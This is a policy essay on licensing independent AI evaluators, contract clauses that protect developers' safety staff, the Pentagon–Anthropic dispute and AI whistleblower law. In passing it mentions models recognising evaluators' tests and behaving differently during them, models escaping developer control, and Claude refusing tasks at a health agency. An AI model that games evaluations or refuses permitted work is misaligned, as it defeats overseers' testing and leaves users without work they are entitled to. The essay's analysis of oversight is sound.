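A regulator could revoke an evaluator's licence more easily than a developer's, because hospitals and government offices may depend on a developer's systems but do not depend on an evaluator. This is one reason to license evaluators instead and require developers to hire them. The government would decide who is competent and independent enough to examine a developer, and the evaluator would do the technical work that officials often cannot do.

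California's experience suggests another reason to license and accredit evaluators. By July 2026, state legislators had written independent audits into seven AI bills, but none of these requirements had become law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). SB 53, the state's main law on frontier models, lost its annual audit before it passed. Business groups had argued in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a field and that auditors needed recognised credentials and legal accountability for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

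That may be too generous to the business groups. Several trade associations opposed SB 813, which offered such rules. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had signed the letter, asked for changes because it doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every industry. But licensing evaluators at least removes the argument that nobody is qualified to do the work.

Some developers want this too. The committee notes that in 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted time to work out the standards. By June 2026 it was calling for compulsory evaluation by independent bodies and suggesting that governments explore licensing those bodies.

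### How the FRONTIER bill would license evaluators

The U.S. FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) contains the most detailed licensing scheme for evaluators, though it is still in committee. Section 5 of the House text covers only very large frontier developers, which over three years have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Smaller frontier developers would need at most a yearly compliance audit, and their auditors would not need a licence.

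To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill does not define independence, but it tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. An organisation that earns its income by testing AI models is arguably part of the AI industry, so whether it counts as independent would depend largely on these rules.

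The applicant would also submit a plan describing its tests, how it would check that developers correct weaknesses, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate to ensure that the models it covers reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The bill defines that level as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

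Once hired, the IVO could demand unredacted records and access to the developer's systems and personnel, a right METR did not have at OpenAI in 2026. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day.

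The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is meant to stop the developer from seeing a bad finding first and pressing for a milder one. But the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft, so the regulations would have to forbid it. After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any weaknesses, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the corrections are adequate.

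If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Because the deadline runs from that determination rather than from the first warning sign, an IVO that feared losing a client could delay the referral by continuing to study the problem.

If Congress passed the same text in early 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, no developer would have to hire an IVO before the middle of 2028.

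### Grounds for revoking a licence

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | The plan lists ten biosecurity specialists, but the IVO employs two |
| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | It promised to test every new model but only reads the developer's own results |
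| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | A developer's largest investor buys the IVO |
| A model it verified does not achieve acceptable risk mitigation | The model gives users help with a cyber weapon that the IVO's tests missed |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Models can recognise its tests and behave differently during them |
| It has not met its duties under section 5 | It sends a report to the developer a week before the Under Secretary |

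An IVO does not lose its licence on the fourth ground if it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and the model failed only because the developer did not make them. The bill also calls for rules on when a failing leads to corrective action and when it leads to loss of the licence, which might allow a milder response.

### Replacing an IVO

A developer that disliked its IVO's findings could hire a different IVO. The bill does not forbid this or require the developer to give notice or reasons. The developer would need another licensed IVO at once, because it must retain one continuously. Its next response to an assessment must name the IVO, so the Under Secretary would learn of the change then and could order a new assessment to check the earlier findings.

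These rules would make it hard to suppress a report that the government already has. They would do less to stop an IVO from softening its next report for fear of losing the client. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on threats to IVOs' independence. A yearly report would come too late to help an IVO that had just lost its contract.

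Congress could fix this with a short amendment requiring a developer to notify the Under Secretary before ending an engagement and allowing the outgoing IVO to file its own account of what happened. American public companies must already disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. As introduced, the bill would give a licensed METR much better access to OpenAI than METR had in 2026, but OpenAI could still replace METR at will.

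### What three states have enacted

California, Connecticut and Illinois all passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026. The table compares them.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Auditors that apply for designation as an IVO | Anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the auditors they hire | Up to five IVOs, and companies that ask them for verification |
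| Whether evaluation is compulsory | No | No, but the auditor must register | Yes, every year | No |
| Independence test | No operational or management dependence on the company assessed, and no payment tied to results | No interest likely to impair independence, no auditing of one's own work, and no job negotiations with the client during the audit | No financial interest in either direction, and no payment tied to results | The applicant submits its own policies on independence and conflicts |
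| Start date | The state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later | 1 July 2027, ending 30 June 2030 |
| Protection for the evaluator's own employees | None | Yes, if they report the auditor's own breaches | Whistleblower terms are for the developer's staff | None, though the same Act protects developers' staff |

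Only the Illinois law makes developers accept evaluation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as the FRONTIER bill. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the yearly audit checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. An IVO under the FRONTIER bill would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The developer hires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois Act.

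Conversely, California will have rules for auditors but no general duty on frontier developers to hire one. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that developers need not engage an IVO. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted version treats an audit only as relevant evidence, which is fairer to injured people but gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits.

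AB 1405 is closer to a real licence, because from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Its independence rules also became weaker before enactment. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an early version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, whereas the final law forbids seeking or accepting one only during the audit. The law still bars a registered firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible job at the client in the area under audit. Accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

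Connecticut enacted its pilot on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary. Companies have some reason to take part, because the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets them use their verification as evidence in injury lawsuits, though not against the state.

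AB 1405's protection for evaluators' own employees has a large gap. It covers reports about their employer's conduct but not the developer's, even though warnings about developers are the main reason to have evaluators. For example, a registered firm may not punish a tester for telling the Attorney General that it skipped half of its interviews, but the clause does not cover her if she reports that the developer hid a dangerous incident.

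### European and international rules

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that member states approve to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the company's competitors. Its managers and assessors must not be directly involved in designing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and it must not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independent judgement.

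The rule on competitors is a useful addition because an evaluator owned by one developer could pass a rival's secrets to its owner or grade the rival too harshly. The FRONTIER bill would probably exclude such an evaluator through its general test of independence from the industry, but Illinois' test, as the law firms describe it, covers only financial interests between the auditor and the developer it audits.

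Article 87 of the AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers who report wrongdoing at another organisation they deal with through their work, so it should cover the tester whom AB 1405 leaves out. However, notified bodies do not routinely assess frontier models, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. The European rules are therefore a good source of wording for a licence, but they provide little evidence of how a licence would work at a frontier developer.

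Outside AI, accreditation bodies mostly rely on the ISO/IEC 17000 series of international standards for organisations that test, inspect or certify. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, makes each laboratory responsible for its own impartiality. The laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work, and it must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and show how it reduces them. These duties are broad enough to suit an AI evaluator, but an assessor may find it hard to prove a breach.

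ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certifier to have a mechanism, often a committee with balanced interests, that advises on its impartiality. If the certifier's managers ignore this advice, the committee may go to the authorities or the accreditation body. An IVO's licence could require something similar, so that a tester whose manager had softened a finding to please a client would have somewhere to report it.

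The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, wrote its AEF-1 standard specifically for outside evaluations of AI. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but it is voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on it may lose work to one that does not. A licensing authority could prevent this by making the standard compulsory for all licence holders. California may partly achieve this without a new law, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

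### A protected channel between staff and evaluators

An IVO with full access to a developer's records would still depend on the developer's staff, because a safety researcher may know which test a manager cancelled before anyone ran it, or which result never reached a report. The FRONTIER bill would give IVOs access to personnel as well as records, although the sponsors' summary mentions only documents and assessments.

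But the bill has no rule against retaliation. A developer could owe $1 million a day for refusing to let an IVO interview a researcher, but it would probably break no rule in the bill if it allowed the interview and then dismissed her for what she said. Knowing this, she might well give guarded answers. If the fear that Korbak and Wang describe at OpenAI is as common as they say, it would make a legal right to interview staff much less useful.

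State whistleblower laws help only partly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law requires large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. It also lets staff use a state hotline. But only the Attorney General can enforce the law, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so employees cannot sue under it. Connecticut bars developers from adopting policies that let them punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, but the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. These laws also suit people who have already decided to report a danger, while a researcher who spends an hour answering an evaluator's questions may have nothing so definite to report.

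A government could protect these conversations through the evaluator's licence, which could forbid an IVO to sign an assessment unless the developer had agreed to certain terms. The licence does not bind the developer, but the bill requires very large developers to use a licensed IVO, so they would have to agree or face penalties. The Under Secretary might be able to set this condition by regulation, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments.

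The terms could be fairly short. The IVO would choose whom to interview, and no manager or company lawyer would attend. The developer would promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering, and would agree that answering an IVO does not breach a confidentiality agreement, even when the answers concern a model's architecture. The IVO would record each interview, keep the record from the developer, and tell the government if anyone it had interviewed lost their job.

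Keeping sources secret would be difficult, because the developer receives each report on the same day as the government. Suppose a developer has 50 safety researchers and an IVO interviews five of them. If its report then mentions a cancelled test, the developer has five suspects. Routinely interviewing all 50 would prevent the developer from narrowing the list by checking who agreed to an interview. This would not help if only three people had known about the test. The IVO would then have to find a document that confirms the story, or give the details to the government separately.

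The bill requires both the developer and the IVO to keep each report and its supporting materials for five years. A developer might argue that these materials include the interview notes, so the regulations should also make clear that they do not.

Such a channel would cover only conversations with the IVO and its subcontractors, who would have their own confidentiality duties and a contract or licence to lose. A researcher who sent the same material to a journalist would have no protection. These limits address the worry developers may have that the channel would give cover to real leakers. If METR had been OpenAI's licensed IVO in 2026, the channel would have protected Korbak's work with METR, and an inspector could have checked METR's records to see what he told them. Balesni's conversation with Greenblatt is a harder case because, although Greenblatt was under contract to METR, they were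 discussing a proposed agreement between companies, which was not part of any assessment of OpenAI.

### Government power over evaluators

A licence would give the government power over the people who check the industry. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would grant and revoke licences, and expert panels would only advise. An administration could refuse to license strict evaluators if it wanted a model released quickly, or put pressure on a developer's IVO if it disliked that developer.

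The bill's definition of acceptable mitigation adds to the danger, because whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is partly a matter of judgement. An official could find an IVO's plan inadequate without showing that it contained a factual mistake. The bill also gives an IVO no right to publish its own findings. The developer publishes a redacted copy, the Under Secretary settles disputes over the redactions, and the full report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The developer and the government could therefore probably keep a finding from the public if both wanted to.

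Federal agencies must usually give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking the licence, and an IVO could challenge a revocation in court. AB 1405 includes a similar safeguard. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive for a small nonprofit, and these protections do less for an evaluator that never receives a licence.

Lawmakers could also divide the power by having an accreditation body outside the department judge evaluators' competence and impartiality against published standards, as already happens with laboratories. The government could then accept any evaluator that passed, and would have to give public reasons for rejecting one. Anthropic's proposal would address enforced silence by leaving evaluators generally free to publish, including about a developer's conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. The same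 freedom should cover criticism of the government.

It also matters whether unlicensed evaluators can keep working. The FRONTIER bill would let METR test models without a licence, so a researcher who had been refused one could still publish a warning. AB 1405 is stricter, but its ban on unregistered auditors applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A university that tested a chatbot for its own research would probably not need to register.

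### Caution and silence among evaluators

Revoking a licence because a verified model failed could make evaluators too cautious. Suppose losing its licence would cost an IVO $100 million in future fees, and adding a doubtful warning to a report costs $100,000 in staff time and the client's goodwill. The IVO would benefit financially from adding the warning if it reduced the chance of revocation by more than 0.1 percentage points. An IVO could therefore justify adding many doubtful warnings, and the developer would have to respond to all of them within 14 days.

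Some excess caution is worth having when the danger is a catastrophe, but a serious warning could go unnoticed among 200 trivial ones. A licence could require the IVO to rank its warnings and estimate how likely each one is to prove correct. Over several years, the authority could check whether about one in ten of the warnings rated at 10% proved correct. This would work for common faults, but catastrophes are too rare to test an evaluator's estimates of them.

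The more worrying possibility is that an IVO might stay silent about its own mistakes. An IVO must send a correction within seven days of concluding that it missed a weakness in an earlier report. But it could still lose its licence, because the exception in the bill does not apply when the failure comes from a deficiency in the IVO's own assessment. An IVO could therefore lose its business by admitting a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

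The bill's rules on lawsuits could also encourage IVOs to stay silent. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity would not cover a developer's claim that a false alarm had delayed a launch, since no catastrophe would have happened. The IVO could argue that the law required it to report, and it would often win, but it would still have to pay its lawyers. Congress could extend the immunity to an IVO's good-faith reports.

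Connecticut's pilot handles failure better because it lets evaluators that used sound methods keep their approval. The state may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval after a verified model causes harm, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, standards or process. The FRONTIER bill could adopt that test and add that an IVO keeps its licence if it promptly corrects an honest mistake.

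A milder sanction, such as an order to replace the lead assessor, would also be a more believable threat than revocation. There may be only two or three licensed IVOs in the first years, so revoking one licence would leave some developers without an evaluator.

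## The case for conditions in government contracts

Licensing developers or evaluators would take new legislation and probably a new regulator, but an agency could protect staff through an ordinary purchase contract. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, proposed the same approach for safety standards. They wanted the US government to set minimum standards for every frontier developer that receives its contracts, ideally through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. They expected leading developers to adopt the standards widely because the contracts are so attractive, and called this a potential middle ground between voluntary and mandatory rules. They supported licensing as well. Their standards cover risk assessment, evaluation, internal audit and security, but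 not the dismissal of staff.

A government buyer has its own reason to make protection for safety staff a condition of the contract. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses a model to summarise patient records, and a safety researcher at the developer finds that it sometimes leaves out allergies. If the developer can dismiss her for continuing to raise the problem, the hospital may not learn of it until a patient is injured. The hospital can ask for this protection without having any authority over the AI industry, because it only wants to hear about defects in something it has paid for.

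### How a clause binds a supplier

A clause binds only the company that signs it, and that company is often not the developer. Defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude through partner companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To reach the developer, the clause has to require the main contractor to put the same terms in its subcontracts, and each subcontractor to do the same. Lawyers call this flowing down, and federal supply-chain clauses already work this way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that these clauses can require contractors and subcontractors to find out where they use a restricted product, report it, and stop using it if the government tells them to.

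If a supplier breaks a clause, the agency can usually withhold some payment until the supplier fixes the problem. For a serious breach, it can terminate the contract and charge the supplier the extra cost of buying elsewhere. The heaviest sanction is debarment, which excludes a company from new federal contracts, normally for up to three years. The agency must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and it may debar the company only to protect the government, not to punish it. A supplier that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which can cost it three times the government's loss.

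### What federal law already protects

Contractors' employees already have some protection. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* forbids federal contractors and subcontractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against employees for certain disclosures, and the Code's *Contractor employees* section sets a similar rule for defence contracts. Section 4712 protects reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and breaches of law, all connected with federal contracts, grants or money. It also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and its text does not require the danger to be connected with any of these. A safety researcher at a contractor could therefore argue that the law covers her warning about a chatbot sold only to the public, although a court might read the section more narrowly.

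To be protected, a worker would need to reasonably believe that her information was evidence of a specific danger. A test in which a model gave working instructions for a weapon would probably count. Balesni, Korbak and Wang's worry about new model architectures is probably too general.

A whistleblower must also report to someone on the law's list, which includes members of Congress, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside federal agencies), the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement and courts. Inside the company, it includes anyone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the law would not have protected Korbak's contact with METR. It might have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, if she took her child-safety concerns to someone on the list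 and OpenAI counted as a government contractor.

The second condition can be hard to establish. In June 2025, the Pentagon announced an award of up to $200 million to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The award was an "other transaction" agreement, which the ordinary procurement regulation does not govern. A developer in this position could argue that its safety researchers work for the parent company, or that it has no contract of the kind the law covers.

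An employee whom the law does cover has a fairly good claim, and she cannot sign away her rights under it. She has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency issues no order within 210 days, she can sue and ask for a jury. She only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That burden of proof would help an employee in a dispute like OpenAI's, where the company alleges misconduct.

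Section 4712 excludes disclosures by intelligence contractors' employees if the disclosures concern intelligence activities or come from work on the contract. Intelligence work may be where a dangerous model matters most. The section also does not cover most independent evaluators. A nonprofit that tests a developer's model is not the developer's employee, and it becomes a subcontractor only if its work is part of the government contract.

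Since 2015, a separate rule in Congress's annual spending laws has barred agencies from contracting with companies whose internal confidentiality agreements stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. The rule protects only reports to investigators, whereas the agreement that OpenAI put to Daniel Kokotajlo restricted public criticism. A warning that a model is dangerous also may not count as a report of waste, fraud or abuse.

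The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation since April 2025 to keep little beyond what statutes require or what is needed for sound purchasing. Officials can shorten or move the clauses on whistleblowers and confidentiality, but they cannot repeal the statutes behind them. The confidentiality rule is less secure than the whistleblower rule because it depends on spending laws that Congress has to renew. A new clause protecting staff, with no statute behind it, would be the kind of rule the rewrite is meant to remove, so for now its supporters would do better to ask Congress, a state or a single willing agency.

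### A model clause

The clause below fills the main gaps in section 4712.

1. It covers everyone at the supplier, its parent and its subsidiaries who works to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the model supplied. It also covers outside evaluators of that model and their staff.
2. The supplier does not dismiss, demote, sue or threaten any of these people, or cut off an evaluator's access, because of a safety concern, a finding or authorised contact between staff and evaluators. Concerns that staff raise as part of their job count.
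3. Staff and evaluators may take any safety information, including trade secrets, to the agency's inspector general, who keeps it confidential.
4. Within five days of dismissing safety staff or ending an evaluator's work, the supplier sends written reasons to the person or organisation affected and to the inspector general.
5. The supplier puts these terms in every subcontract for the model. A reseller must get the developer to sign them.
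6. If the inspector general finds a breach, the agency withholds 10% of each monthly payment until the supplier corrects it. After 90 days the agency may end the contract, and for repeated breaches it may propose debarment.
7. The agency may waive a term only by publishing its reasons.

The invented developer from the licensing example could save $20 million by dismissing a safety lead who objects to a launch. If 3% of its $3 billion monthly revenue comes from government, that is $90 million a month, of which the agencies would together withhold $9 million. If the developer dismissed her, launched the model and reinstated her two months later, it would get all $18 million back and lose about $180,000 in interest at 8% a year. Withholding would therefore do little to stop the dismissal, but it would give the developer a growing reason to take her back.

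Termination is a more serious threat. If the developer had a year left on its contracts, it would lose $1.08 billion in revenue, so it would be better off keeping her if it put the chance of termination above about 1.9%. It would lose $3.24 billion from three years of debarment, so a chance of just over 0.6% would be enough to make keeping her the better choice. Both thresholds are low, and an agency with a choice of suppliers could probably convince the developer that the risk exceeds them.

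If her objection would stop a model worth $5 billion to the company, even certain debarment would cost less than listening to her. A clause backed by 3% of revenue is therefore strongest in small and medium disputes, and it weakens as the company stands to gain more from ignoring a warning. It is also weak when an agency cannot easily do without the model, because the official who would have to end the contract is usually the one who needs it. It gives no protection at a developer that sells nothing to government.

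### Buyer or regulator

American law gives a state more freedom when it buys than when it regulates, and two Supreme Court cases show how the Court distinguishes the two. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Court struck the policy down because the state was using its purchases to punish labour violations, a task Congress had left to federal authorities. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour required every contractor on the project to accept a labour agreement that ruled out strikes. The Court allowed this because the agency was trying to complete one project efficiently, as a private buyer might.

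A clause about the safety of the model that a state is buying resembles the contract condition in *Boston Harbor*. A refusal to deal with any developer that had ever punished workers for a joint protest would be much closer to the ban in *Gould*. Developers usually sell versions of the same model to everyone, so a clause limited to the state's version would still cover largely the same people who test the model for other customers.

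Federal agencies also face legal limits on the conditions they can set for contractors. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with federal labour law. Congress could remove any doubt about a clause protecting AI safety staff by authorising it. States may still be able to set conditions on the AI they buy even if Congress overrides their other AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 order calling for such a federal law proposed to exempt states' own purchases of AI.

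### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The main objection to using government purchases this way is that a government can use them just as easily to weaken safety as to protect it. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic give up safety restrictions on its model.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either use. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to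 stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that officials gave no notice or hearing before imposing what National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes as effectively a permanent debarment. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures the memo was meant to justify. But CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that her order does not require the government to buy from Anthropic.

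On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whereas the statute in Lin's case refers to an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show bad intent, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's speech. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute did require malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, while Lin's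 order blocks the broader ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

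The Pentagon has a reasonable argument as a buyer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals court accepted the related concern that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Some of the evidence for this was weak. One set of refusals occurred at a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. But a buyer does not need proof of danger to prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions, and even Lin left the Pentagon free to choose one.

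The appeals ruling may matter more to safety staff than the original dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's expressed concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy. If a supplier's doubts can count as evidence that it is a risk, its lawyers have a reason to discourage safety researchers from writing theirs down. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to the company being designated a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

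The dispute is also the best available evidence of how much a developer will concede to keep government business, and Anthropic did not concede the two terms it cared about most. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the original agreement. It now estimates the lost business at billions, yet it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). A staff clause would require a much smaller concession than those Anthropic refused to make, so most developers would probably sign one. But a developer that strongly objected could afford to turn down the contract.

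Supporters of a staff clause can fairly reply that the Pentagon did not need their example, because governments already use contracts to pursue many other policies. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) describes how the same administration has been using them to enforce its employment policies. Presidents have also revoked contractor rules that their predecessors made. Giving up the staff clause would therefore not stop anyone from writing a harmful one. The objection is much stronger against clauses that officials alone can write and rewrite than against protections in a statute. Congress began section 4712 as a four-year trial in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016, and an agency cannot bargain it away. Under that section, a contractor may not punish a protected whistleblower at a government official's request, unless the official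 had the authority to give a binding order and did so.

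## The case for personal legal rights instead

Section 4712 lets an employee of a government contractor go to court if the agency does nothing about her complaint. Supporters of personal legal rights want every worker at an AI developer to be able to do the same, whether or not the developer has a licence or a government contract. They argue mainly that conditions leave enforcement to officials, who may be short of staff, friendly with the developer or dependent on its models. A dismissed researcher has a strong reason to pursue the case because she has lost her income.

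A lawsuit can also bring out evidence. If a claim survives the early stages, an American court can order the developer to hand over emails and its managers to testify under oath. That would be especially useful in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2026, where the company has published no details of the alleged misconduct. But a worker can sue only if a law gives her grounds, because private employers in the United States can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid.

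### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the most important existing protection, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also covers duty speech, meaning reports she makes as part of her job.

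According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the biggest gap in section 1102.5 is that a dangerous act may break no law. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can give very effective help with a biological weapon, and the developer releases the model anyway. Section 1102.5 would not protect a researcher who warned the government unless she reasonably believed that the release was illegal. The section also lets employers act against staff who disclose trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected breach of law.

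The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), fills part of the first gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or another covered employee with power to deal with it.

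Under SB 53, a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a harmful theft of a model or a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who study catastrophic risks. An engineer whose job might not fit the definition would have to guess whether the law covers her, and would find out only after losing her job and suing.

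The harm threshold is also demanding. Like the FRONTIER bill, SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A warning that a model could help terrorists make conventional explosives would not qualify, however many people might die. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face could have cited the second or third of these conditions, but she would still have needed reasonable cause to expect a risk of harm on that scale.

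Staff can sometimes avoid the threshold by reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a test it promised to run is breaking state law. Any employee can report that under section 1102.5, including one who does not work on safety. This may be the more useful protection, since showing that a company skipped a test is much easier than estimating how many people a model might kill. However, its value depends on what the framework promises, and the developer writes the framework.

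SB 53 does not mention reports that employees make as part of their job. A developer could argue that a researcher who reports a danger to her manager is only doing her job and so is not protected. A court would probably reject this, because the law protects only people whose job is to deal with such risks, and the argument would leave them with very little protection inside the company. But the legislature could have prevented the dispute by copying a few words from section 1102.5.

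A less obvious weakness is that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A federal agency could therefore weaken a Californian's rights by agreeing secrecy terms with her employer, although federal whistleblower law might still protect her.

### What the legislature removed

According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the bill passed, narrowed that coverage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Removing contractors was a large cut, because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry and developers frequently use them to test models.

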